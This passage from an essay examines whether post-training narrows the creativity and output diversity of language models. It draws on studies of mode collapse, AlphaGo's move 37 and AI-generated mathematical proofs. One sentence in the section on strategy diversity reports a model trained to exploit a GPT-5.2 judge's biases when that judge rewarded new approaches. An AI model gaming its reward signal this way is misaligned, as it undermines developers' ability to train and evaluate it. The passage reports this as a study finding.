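### A rival explanation: the training objective

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, put the blame on the objective and not on the raters. ("KL" refers to Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of drift in the penalty.) They use the same formula for the ideal model to compare two answers:

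$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as common, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the higher-scoring answer's probability relative to the other's by more than $10^{43}$. The effect is the same whether the difference comes from typicality bias or from a small random error in the reward model.

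The formula also covers tasks with checkable answers, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1. Because any two correct answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, and they keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever $\beta$ is. If the base model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the ideal trained model. This training can make wrong answers rarer, but it never makes an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

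Both explanations rest on the same formula, so they are mathematically compatible. They differ over why good answers get unequal rewards, and so they make different predictions. If two jokes are equally good and equally typical, typicality bias leaves each at 50%. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, a weak penalty and a tiny accidental difference in reward are enough to make one of them disappear.

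The two accounts can also differ on the direction of the collapse. Typicality bias always pushes a model towards what the base model already favoured. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument implies that a model can instead collapse onto a rarer answer if that answer has a slightly higher reward. In one of their examples, the more common of two good answers has a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. The more common answer stays ahead while the penalty weight $\beta$ is above about 0.13, and the rarer one overtakes it below that. If developers could remove the raters' bias, the narrowing should ease on Zhang and colleagues' account, but on GX-Chen and colleagues' account it could continue if the penalty is weak.

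An experiment with no human raters shows that typicality bias can't be the only cause. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They varied the penalty and repeated the training with different random seeds. In all but one of the runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

The ideal solution doesn't fully explain this result either, because it should keep the original ratio between the numbers, and a run that ended with only 2s did not. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only resists it. Its remedy divides the reward for an outcome by the probability of that outcome, so a rare success gets a larger reward. *Binary Rewards and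 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to a weak penalty combined with a model that can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. Training then favours whichever reachable model gives valid answers most reliably, even if that model has lost the base model's range.

### Which stage narrows the outputs

All of these explanations concern preference tuning or reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning comes first and may have narrowed the model already. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to separate the stages. As Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) report in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Kirk and colleagues found that alignment helped models generalise but made their outputs less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. Diversity fell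 less across answers to different prompts than across answers to the same prompt. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) add in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk and colleagues found RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions, a detail that citations of the study often leave out.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 through post-training. This was possible because the Allen Institute, which developed the model, had released it after each stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages with different data. Think learns to write out its reasoning from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. Instruct learns to answer directly. Its supervised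 fine-tuning starts from the model produced by Think's supervised fine-tuning and uses examples from a wider range of sources.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics and stories. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks:

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
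| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

DPO reduced diversity only slightly in Think but substantially in Instruct, probably because Think had little diversity left to lose. Both versions ended up with nearly the same diversity. Researchers who tested only Think would blame supervised fine-tuning for the loss, while those who started with Instruct after supervised fine-tuning would blame DPO.

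Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models that skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Their training had no penalty for drifting from the base model, so a missing penalty isn't enough by itself to make a model's diversity collapse on every task. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and models rewarded for writing programs that passed tests kept 88%. But all six were much less reliable than Think, solving at most 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with Think's 93%.

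The base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones would be, while the final models' stories, after post-training, were only about as varied as 2.6. But a language model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's stories used a much wider variety of word sequences than the base model's, even though their meanings were more alike, so someone who measured only the wording would conclude that post-training had made the model more diverse.

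On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues examined how much of the lost diversity had consisted of mistakes. When they counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained in one set of programming tasks, 38% in another, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements. This fits Shypula and colleagues' finding that counting only valid outputs can change the conclusion about diversity, but it also shows that models lose variety among good answers.

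### Four things that "alignment" may name

A claim that alignment narrows a model could be about its chat format, its training in reasoning, its preference tuning or its safety training. The chat format is the set of markers that identify who is speaking. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yun and colleagues that found these markers alone can reduce diversity. Leaving them out can also distort a comparison. When Sumita and colleagues gave models plain text without the markers, the aligned version of Qwen 2.5 translated and summarised worse than its base model.

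Think's large early loss of variety came from training it on reasoning, but apparently not from the act of reasoning. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning, it made more mistakes on the harder tasks, and its answers were hardly more varied, except in stories, where variety rose slightly. They attribute the loss to the training examples, which came from only two models. A developer could presumably preserve more variety by training on a broader set of reasoning examples.

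Preference tuning clearly has its own effect on diversity. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, the base model scored 45.4% for diversity in poems. Models asked for one poem at a time scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop in points, but preference tuning with DPO then cut the remaining score by almost half.

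None of these studies varied safety training on its own, so they don't show whether teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests makes its poems duller. Attributing the rich aromas in West and Potts's coffee poems to safety training would require other evidence. Zhang and colleagues did check whether their prompt made models less safe, and report that it didn't. This suggests that a model can produce considerably more varied output and still refuse dangerous requests.

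### What prompting can show

The Tulu 3 experiment also provides the most direct evidence of what a tuned model can still do. With verbalized sampling, the models' poems scored about 30% for diversity after every training stage. After DPO, this was nearly three times the score for poems requested one at a time and about two-thirds of the base model's score.

The prompt contained no poems or ideas for poems, so the variety had to come from the model. Similarly, someone who hasn't spoken French for years but answers fluently when a person addresses them in French still knew the language. If they could speak it only after a six-week course, it would be hard to say how much they had remembered and how much they had learned.

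However, a prompt can also teach a model something new. A model given 50 unusual poems might imitate them without having been able to write anything similar before. Evidence from prompting is strongest when the prompt is short and reveals nothing about the answers, as is the case here. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sampling a model in a mixture of languages also increased variety without retraining.

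Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training has ended. Their experiment doesn't support such a broad claim. They made models answer without reasoning, which didn't restore diversity. They didn't ask for several answers at once, and that change of prompt could work even though the first one failed.

The missing third of the base model's diversity may be an ability that the tuned models lost, or another prompt might bring it out. Some of it may also come from the base model's incoherence, because the score gives credit for any difference in meaning. Zhang and colleagues showed that tuned models can still produce a range of poems, which isn't quite what West and Potts's contest was about. They didn't test whether a tuned model's best poem was as original as the base model's best.

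### Changing the weights without training

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) made models more original by changing their weights without further training. They ran a model on prompts like "Surprise me" and prompts like "Be precise", and scored how strongly each weight contributed in each case. They then made the weights that were important only for the creative prompts slightly larger. The method needs no examples of creative writing.

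They applied it to six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and had 720 people rate the results. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, originality ratings rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise ratings by 0.43. When the task was to invent game-show challenges, originality ratings rose by 0.40. One altered model proposed hollowing out a book, gluing in strips of wood and playing it as a marimba.

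The raters also found the new uses less useful, so by the standard definition the models hadn't necessarily become more creative. The models' accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by about three percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to protect the weights important for the test, accuracy fell slightly further, so originality and factual accuracy may rely on overlapping parts of the model.

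Strengthening existing weights seems more like bringing out an ability than teaching one. But Schapiro and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that scored best for each model on a test of naming unrelated words, which gave the procedure some information about what counts as creative. They also had no base models for comparison, so although the altered models were more original than before, they may not have recovered anything that post-training took away.

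Sumita and colleagues built hybrids from a base model and its aligned version. Each hybrid passed text through the aligned model's layers up to some point, then through the base model's remaining layers. With Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of about 7 billion parameters, nearly all the hybrids gave answers more varied in meaning than the aligned model's. In most settings, they also balanced diversity and quality better than changing the temperature did. Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translations and summaries, so the more varied stories may have been worse.

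Joining the two models is an attractive repair because it takes few resources and developers can choose where to join them. But it is poor evidence that the aligned model kept its ability, since half of the hybrid may be the base model. We learn little from the hybrid's success about whether the replaced parts of the aligned model could have been made to work.

### Why recovery by retraining shows less

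Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to social surveys, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They measured diversity by how often two answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between two answers, two randomly chosen people will match half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 80% of the time and the other 20%, two of its answers will match $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, or 1.36 times the human rate.

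Before retraining, three of the four instruction-tuned models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as different people did. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate, so fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied. On programming problems, each model's programs were initially 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to each other as people's programs were. Some models were therefore more varied than people, and retraining made those less varied.

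Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model's rate of matching differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them, which measures how badly the model predicts the target. Any model that learns to predict people's answers well enough must therefore become about as varied as people, even if it starts with random weights, as some of the small models in their experiments did. Since a model that starts this way has no earlier ability to recover, variety after training isn't evidence that the variety was in the model all along.

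Karouzos and colleagues' results include a similar case. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from Think's narrowed model and typically restored 40% of the lost diversity. But it used about 2.2 million examples, more than enough to teach a model something new. Retraining is better evidence of whether an ability was lost when it is brief and the model improves at things the examples didn't cover.

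Other repairs change preference tuning itself. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the reward of any answer that is good enough but rare in the base model. The bonus is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the base model's probability for its most probable good answer and its probability for the rare one. For the jokes at 60% and 40%, the rarer one gets a bonus of $\beta \log 1.5$, which cancels the difference in the base model's probabilities, so the ideal model tells each joke half the time. When they added the bonus to their experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs ended with a model that produced both about equally often.

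They also tried the bonus on open-ended requests to a small chat model. On average, its answers fell into 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 3.9 or 4.0 after standard reinforcement learning. The answers also scored higher on a separate reward model. However, the embedding-based measure of diversity didn't improve, so whether the bonus worked on this task depends partly on how diversity is measured. *PRISM* (2026) instead trained a model to respond to a control over its sampling, and preserved diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

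Like diverse preference optimization, these methods show that developers can avoid some of the narrowing. But because the resulting models kept their variety, they don't show whether an ordinary aligned model has lost the ability to give varied answers or just doesn't give them by default.

### When asking stops working

The strongest evidence for a real loss comes from an experiment on values. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to take one side in everyday decisions where cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They used versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and several training methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. As training went on, they asked each model what to do, both without mentioning any values and with explicit instructions to answer from one side or the other.

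The models soon took the trained side by default, which was the purpose of the training. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the opposite side, even on topics the training hadn't covered. Dierking and colleagues call this a loss of steerability. A weaker penalty for diverging from the original model made the loss worse.

A model might fail such a test because it can no longer identify the answer the instruction calls for, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues showed the models two answers and asked which one expressed a given value. The models that couldn't follow the instruction mostly couldn't recognise the right answer either, which looks more like a lost ability than a changed default.

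But the models had lost less than it seemed. Some that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with further training. Dierking and colleagues then trained the most affected Llama models only to recognise which answer went with which value. After a small number of updates, the rate at which the models followed instructions on unseen questions rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default mostly stayed the same. This quick recovery suggests that the models still had much of the knowledge, but it doesn't prove it. The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from that similarity.

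The experiment was deliberately extreme. It trained each model towards one side of a single value, whereas developers of real assistants combine many aims, and it tested opinions rather than stories or poems. But it shows that training can change a default so much that plain instructions no longer undo it, so a prompt that works on today's models may not work after heavier training.

Preference tuning doesn't seem to have removed Tulu 3's ability to write varied poems. DPO cut the diversity of its poems almost in half when Zhang and colleagues asked for them one at a time, but made little difference when they asked for several at once, each with a probability. If Tulu 3 did lose some of this ability, it probably happened earlier, during the supervised fine-tuning that trained it to answer requests.

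## Move 37 and AI proofs: originality that can be checked

West and Potts had to ask people which poems were good, and people disagree. Go and mathematics have a test of value that doesn't depend on taste, because a program either wins or loses and a proof is either valid or invalid. A move or a proof can therefore turn out to be good even if every expert dislikes it at first.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. At move 37 of the second game, it put a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Strong players rarely did this so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take the territory along the edge. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and the match, and professionals came to admire the move.

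### How AlphaGo found the move

DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo describes a slightly earlier version, which worked like this:

1. A policy network learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions, much as a base model learns to predict text.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves that led to wins more likely.
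3. Games played by the improved copy trained a value network, which estimates from a position who will win.
4. During a match, a search program simulated many continuations. The policy network suggested moves, and the value network helped judge the resulting positions. AlphaGo then played the move that the search had tried most often.

After the match, David Silver, who led the research, told *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The search could still find such a move because of how it chose what to simulate. In each position, it picked the move $a$ with the highest value of

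$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that tried move $a$, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations so far, $n(a)$ is the number of those that tried the move, and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose $c$ is 5 and there are only two moves to consider. The conventional one has a probability of 50% and an average result of 0.1. The strange one has a probability of one in 10,000, and its $Q$ starts at 0 because the search hasn't tried it. The search first tries the strange move after about 50,000 simulations. If the results are good, $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning to it. Imitation of humans affects how soon the search tries a move, but the results determine whether AlphaGo plays it.

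Optimization produced an original move in Move 37 because AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, regardless of how closely its play resembled that of humans. Most moves that humans would play once in 10,000 games are blunders, so being improbable doesn't make a move good.

The 2016 paper also contains an early example of reinforcement learning narrowing a model. The copy trained by self-play beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games, yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the imitation network to suggest moves. DeepMind's researchers suggested that this was because humans choose a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. Reinforcement learning did, however, give better results for the value network.

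Langland-Hassan offers AlphaGo as an example of historical creativity, Boden's term for an idea nobody has had before. Novelty alone is easy in Go, because most games soon reach a position that has never occurred. Move 37 was original in a stronger sense because it went against what experts expected. In Boden's terms it was exploratory, since the rules had always allowed it.

### Insight without general ability

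In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists use for animals. In a classic experiment, a chimpanzee sees a banana hanging out of reach and stacks boxes to get it. If the chimpanzee worked out the solution before moving the boxes, it did more than learn by trial and error. Halina argues that AlphaGo's search is comparable, because it tries out sequences of moves internally before making one.

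Halina thinks AlphaGo lacked domain generality, the other part of creative problem solving. An animal can use what it knows about boxes to solve a different problem, but AlphaGo couldn't use what it had learned for anything except Go.

This seems a good reason to deny that AlphaGo had the kind of intelligence chimpanzees have, but it is a weaker reason to deny that move 37 was creative. A person who was brilliant at Go and hopeless at everything else could surely play a creative move. Language models are also much more general than AlphaGo, since the same model can now write a sonnet and work on an open problem in mathematics.

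### Proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. They wrote this in September 2026, before most of that autumn's results.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the conjecture in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all the products you can make by multiplying together one number from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half the products have a minus sign. For a grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the permanent is $ad + bc$ and the determinant is $ad - bc$.

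That small difference makes the permanent much harder to compute than the determinant for large grids. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. The new proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's proof shows that an $n$-by-$n$ grid requires at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations, where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times".

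Fortnow traces Anthropic's proof to older tools. The proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases. It handles one with a standard argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Mathematicians have used diagonalization since Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century.

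Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book" but describes the step before it, a kind of compression, as highly nontrivial. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that had used advanced geometry to study a closely related question.

Aaronson's first impression was that the two companies' proofs use similar techniques. If so, the two systems may have produced less variety than one would expect from two proofs, like the models that all wrote that time is a river. But the technique may also be the most natural one that works, and people often make the same discovery independently.

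### Classifying a proof by Boden's kinds

An AI proof is easiest to classify once human experts have had time to study it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8.

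In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected that any such proof would need new concepts, but Dunn himself had helped develop some of the techniques it used. Maksym Radziwiłł, another number theorist, says that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this result.

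By these accounts, the proof is a clear case of combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. It also meets Boden's three requirements because it was new, surprising and valuable.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) gives a similar verdict, "combination as architecture, leaning new". The proof rewrites a sum connected with the primes in terms of cubic Gauss sums. It then uses a known symmetry of the Gauss sums to reach a family of simpler objects, for which a suitable estimate already existed. Each part was already available, and the discovery was that they fit together.

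Every valid proof is also exploratory in one sense, because the axioms of mathematics already allowed it. A proof checker accepts only steps that follow its rules, so a proof that passes can't have changed them. A transformational proof would have to change the concepts or methods mathematicians use.

Xie looked for new methods in 38 of the 372 groups of related results in OpenAI's October release, and several were graded "new". One of them is a proof that no general procedure can determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians already knew this for whole numbers, and a common plan for extending the result to fractions was to find an equation that picks out the whole numbers among them. The AI proof doesn't use such an equation. Calling this a transformation seems too strong. It looks a little like Kekulé dropping the requirement that molecules be open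 strings, but the common plan was never a requirement.

Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 groups. The grades are provisional because AI systems assigned them after reading the proofs and searching, not exhaustively, for precedents. Xie also chose groups for the fame of their problems, and the most original methods may be in work on less famous problems.

Surprise is harder to assess than novelty because it depends on who is surprised, and about what. Nearly everyone expected the permanent to be hard to compute, so the methods were the surprising part of the VP ≠ VNP proofs. With matrix multiplication, the answer was surprising too. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes roughly $n^\omega$ steps for large $n$, and many experts were confident that $\omega$ is 2, but OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*,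 was shocked by the answer and even more shocked that AI could prove any lower bound above 2.

### The Riemann hypothesis and understanding

Three days before the proofs about the permanent, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four machine checks, one with an independently written checker, found no errors.

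Nobody can yet classify this proof by Boden's kinds of creativity with much confidence. A draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with AI systems lists published results the proof uses, so at least some of the proof's parts are old. But the guide still leaves thirteen of the necessary statements unproved. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

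The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage thinks that a proof and somebody's understanding of it have become separate. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, and takes it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that the comparison wrongly suggests a lack of agency, and admits not knowing how to judge Alpöge's achievement.

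The comparison leaves out the hardest part, which is finding the one book that contains a proof when nearly every book in that library is gibberish. If Boden is right that creativity includes discarding what is worthless, that search is most of the creative work. It is less clear whether the proof meets the agency condition. Alpöge intended to prove the hypothesis and chose the approach, but he doesn't fully understand the result, and Claude supplied many of the steps.

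The proof's value is also open to dispute. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics aims at understanding, and that answers alone are not its main value. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something people can share and gain insight from. By that definition, the 17 million unread lines are not yet a proof.

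Their definition seems too strict, because under it an argument could become a proof years after somebody wrote it, even if the text never changed. But they are right that a checker tests only whether an argument is correct. If developers reward a model for every argument that passes, a clear proof gets the same reward as an unreadable one. Under the standard definition of creativity, the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is effective if effectiveness means settling the question, but so far much less so if it means helping people understand the primes.

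### The same model on ordinary research

Also in November, three computer scientists published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network and uses no randomness, a combination researchers had wanted for decades. In a passage Aaronson quotes, the three write that AI, "specifically 6.2 Astra", generated the paper's main ideas with minimal human intellectual intervention.

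GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's model for the public, so it has been through post-training. The spanning-tree result is therefore good evidence against the broadest claim about alignment, that a post-trained model can't have original ideas. It doesn't rule out that post-training made the model less original, because nobody has reported what its base model could have done.

The same model did much worse at Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI. Epoch tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six recent models,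 including GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

The quasi-Riemann proof also reused old ideas, so reuse can't be the whole problem. Relying on first attempts may matter more. In mathematics, a model can make many attempts and a checker can reject the bad ones. A research plan has no such checker, so the model has to judge its own work, and it may be worse at choosing ideas than at coming up with them. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

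Epoch's averages also include every task a model did badly, whereas a paper about spanning trees appears only if somebody found an algorithm. Hong's results don't show that alignment caused the weakness, since Epoch didn't compare base models with aligned ones.

### What more attempts can find

When a checker can identify the correct outputs, researchers measure the value of a larger selection budget (more outputs to choose from) with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

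$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model's overall score is the average over all the problems.

Suppose there are two problems. A base model solves the first with a probability of 0.05 per attempt and the second with a probability of 0.01. After reinforcement learning, the tuned model solves the first with a probability of 0.6 but never solves the second. Their scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
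|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The tuned model is ten times as good as the base model for someone who reads one answer. With 28 or more attempts, the base model scores higher, because the tuned model can't score above 0.50 with any number of attempts.

No experiment could confirm the assumption that the tuned model has zero probability of solving the second problem. It could fail 256 times in a row and still have a success rate of about 1%, the same as the base model's. Only failures on many problems, or far more failed attempts on this one, would be strong evidence that the tuned model had lost an ability.

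Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models typically overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With enough attempts, the base models solved nearly everything the trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones.

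One reply is that some of the base models' successes were luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing will find it within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts.

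Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model couldn't solve in any number of attempts, although on some mathematics tests the range of problems it could solve didn't grow. The original model had already learned from another model's solutions, so the study didn't make a comparison with a base model.

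Move 37 is a reason to be careful with Yue and colleagues' conclusion. If a network that imitates humans gives the move a probability of one in 10,000, it has about a 63% chance of playing it at least once in 10,000 attempts. By pass@k, the network could already produce the move before any reinforcement learning. But it could not identify the move as better than thousands of other rare moves, and learning to do that was a real improvement.

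### Fewer problems or fewer methods

Training can also leave a model able to solve more problems, but in fewer ways. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, separated these two effects. They had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions to mathematics problems by approach, for example algebraic or geometric, and its decisions matched human labels 85% of the time. The table compares two base models with the same models after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning:

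| | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 32 attempts | Approaches among 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 15% | 60% | 2.3 |
| After GRPO | 28% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 19% | 67% | 2.0 |
| After GRPO | 37% | 72% | 1.8 |

The trained models were still ahead at 32 attempts, though the base models might have overtaken them at 256. But the trained models used fewer approaches. The last column counts only correct solutions, so the drop in variety can't be explained by fewer mistakes.

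Lee and colleagues also tested training methods meant to preserve diversity. Models trained with most of these methods used even fewer approaches than models trained with ordinary GRPO, because the methods rewarded differences in wording or equations, which a model can vary without changing its approach. Rewarding whatever GPT-5.2 counted as a new approach didn't work either, because the model learned to exploit GPT-5.2's biases.

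d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoided judges by using tasks in which software can tell both whether a solution is correct and whether it differs from the others. In one task, the model colours the points of a network so that linked points never match, and several colourings are valid. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three kinds of reinforcement learning on five types of task. In 14 of the 15 combinations, its correct solutions became less varied. On programming problems, it went from solving 73 of 128 in more than one way to solving as few as 22.

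Leading models also repeated themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, coloured each of 128 networks eight times and got all 1,024 right, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per network. Even 512 attempts at each programming problem produced only one to four different solutions, when hundreds were possible. The base model wasn't available for comparison, so these figures don't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition. A higher temperature sometimes produced more solutions, so the repetition is partly default behaviour that sampling settings can change.

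Every correct solution earns the same reward. In GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal model, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. But real training uses a limited number of samples, so a solution that happens to appear more often gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common. Once a solution is rare enough, it stops appearing in the samples and training can't bring it back.

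d'Aliberti and colleagues prevented much of this by saving one example of each correct solution the model found and training on all the saved examples equally. Across three sizes of model, this improved both accuracy and variety compared with the same training without it. The narrowing therefore isn't a necessary cost of learning to be correct.

### Correctness and approval

The results from Go and mathematics don't transfer directly to preference tuning, because the rewards are different. When the reward is for correctness, a valid proof earns full reward even if it is strange. Preference tuning rewards answers that raters approve of, so if raters have a typicality bias, a strange answer can score lower than an ordinary one that is no better.

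If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on professionals' ratings of individual moves, the training would probably have discouraged move 37, because some of the experts watching thought it was a mistake. The actual training depended only on who won.

The studies of narrowing don't transfer directly either. Training feedback may lead a model to colour a network the same way every time, even though every valid colouring earns the same reward. A model that keeps describing the rich aroma of coffee may instead have learned that raters like such descriptions. Saving and replaying every correct solution works for network colouring because software can recognise a correct answer. To do the same for poems, developers would first have to decide which ones were worth saving.

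## Experiments that could decide the disagreement

No program can check a poem the way Lean checks a proof. To compare models on thousands of poems and stories, researchers have replaced human readers with psychological tests, formulas that count new phrases, and language models that grade the writing. A better experiment on whether alignment suppresses creativity won't settle much if these methods don't measure creativity.

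### Language models as judges

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared such instruments with people's opinions of 200 short stories. Half came from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, rated the same stories using the same definitions. These are the average ratings:

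| | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, rated by people | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| Creativity, rated by Llama | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise, rated by people | 3.20 | 3.07 |
| Surprise, rated by Llama | 4.77 | 4.90 |

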